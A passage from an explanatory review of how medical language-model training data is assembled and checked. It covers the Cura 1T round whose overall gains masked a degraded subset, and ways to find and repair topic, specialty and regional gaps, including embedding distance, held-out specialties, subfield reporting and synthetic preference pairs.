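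None of these experiments varied the specialty, language or region of expert-written preference pairs. The results make it plausible that such pairs help somewhat beyond their own topics, but not that the pairs help equally across specialties, languages and regions.

### A higher average and a damaged subset

Training can also damage answers that were already good. *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trillion-parameter healthcare model trained in rounds. In each round, an AI agent looks for the model's failures on medical tests and creates training examples to correct them, then a person keeps or discards the result.

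On HealthBench, the base model lost marks mostly by omitting points that physicians wanted. A round of training on such points raised its score from 0.503 to 0.601 on HealthBench Professional and from 0.222 to 0.332 on the Hard version. But on what the paper calls the degraded subset, scores fell by 0.252 and 0.508, and the team discarded the round. When asked for the US billing codes for sciatica, the base model had correctly given M54.30 for an unspecified side, but the retrained model gave the incomplete code M54.3.

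The paper doesn't report the subset's size or how the team chose it. If the subset was a tenth of the Hard cases, scores on the other cases rose by about 0.18 on average, enough to keep the subset's drop from showing in the overall score. If the team picked the cases because their scores had dropped, part of the drop is due to chance, since a model's answers vary from one sample to the next.

A second round with cleaner data and shorter training scored higher, at 0.634 and 0.372, but the paper doesn't report the subset's scores after that round. For other skills, the team added "retention anchors", examples of things the model already did well. Training on corrected reasoning alone had lowered accuracy on expert exam questions from 56.9% to 54.1%. A mixture of medical knowledge and anchors raised it to 60.3%, but the team didn't measure their effects separately. The team trained the model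 with SFT, reinforcement learning and self-distillation instead of preference pairs.

NADA's selection rule discarded the kind of prompt that could have served as an anchor, though the millions of other examples in its training mixture may have served the same purpose.

### Measuring and repairing gaps

Topic quotas reserve a minimum number of prompts for each subject. They prevent obvious gaps, but only in the subjects listed. Yan and colleagues started from the 55 medical specialties recognised in the European Union and kept the 15 that had more than 500 questions, which made up about 70% of their data. A quota based on those 15 would leave out the other 40. Teams can also meet a quota by rewording the same question.

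Embedding distance can find gaps that aren't on any list. A builder collects real questions, measures how far each one is from its nearest training prompt, and sends the farthest ones to experts. This takes little effort, but embeddings capture subject and wording better than the details that determine the answer. "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and "Can I take paracetamol with warfarin?" would probably have similar embeddings, although a pharmacist would answer them differently. A filter that removes near-duplicates could delete one of them.

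Holding out whole specialties tests whether training carries over to subjects the data lacks. A random split can't show this because, as *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) points out, a test from the training source measures whether a model learned that source's preferences, not whether they remain useful elsewhere. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) has a design that could be copied, although it tests small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. It trains them on seven randomly chosen specialties, tests them on eight others and repeats this with five different divisions, using textbook wording throughout so that only the specialty changes. Preference training would need a separate run for each division, and a builder can't hold out a specialty for which there are no questions.

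Sampling users' questions is the most direct check on whether a dataset contains what people ask. Lyu and colleagues found their 7,034 medical prompts by searching 103,575 prompts from public chatbot data. Such a sample represents people who already use chatbots and will include few rare emergencies, but experts can add those from a list. To go beyond the questions that physicians had reviewed, the team condensed their criteria into 119 reusable principles and applied them to 16,872 new questions. This extends the range of questions with little extra work, but the principles will miss any concern that was absent from the original criteria.

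Reporting results by subfield would reveal a loss like Cura 1T's if it fell mainly in one subfield. *InclusionMed* (2026) does this for ten leading models on HealthBench Professional. Their median score was 60.6 in obstetrics and gynaecology and 49.4 in psychiatry, where individual models ranged from 23.0 to 70.2. Small subfields are hard to measure precisely because they have few examples. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports clinicians' preferences only for specialties with at least 100 comparisons, and even 100 leave a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If NADA's 150 test prompts followed the topic shares of its training data, only about five would cover economics and finance.

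The tests also have gaps in regional coverage. *InclusionMed* could identify a country for 338 of its 1,034 tasks, and 318 of those were set in the United States. Results can't be reported by region until someone writes tasks for the other regions.

Once a builder has found a gap, a language model can write pairs to fill it, but training on them can make the model's answers less varied. For news articles, Karouzos and colleagues used a larger model's summaries as chosen answers and the original human summaries as rejected ones. SFT and DPO on this data raised the news win rate to 78.5%, and a tenth of the data gave 77.1%. However, the trained model's summaries of the same article became nearly identical in meaning, and about 10% of its summaries followed a template that opened with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human ones. Since a tenth of the data worked almost as well,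 a team that wants more variety could instead ask several experts to answer a small set of prompts on the missing topic and keep every good answer.
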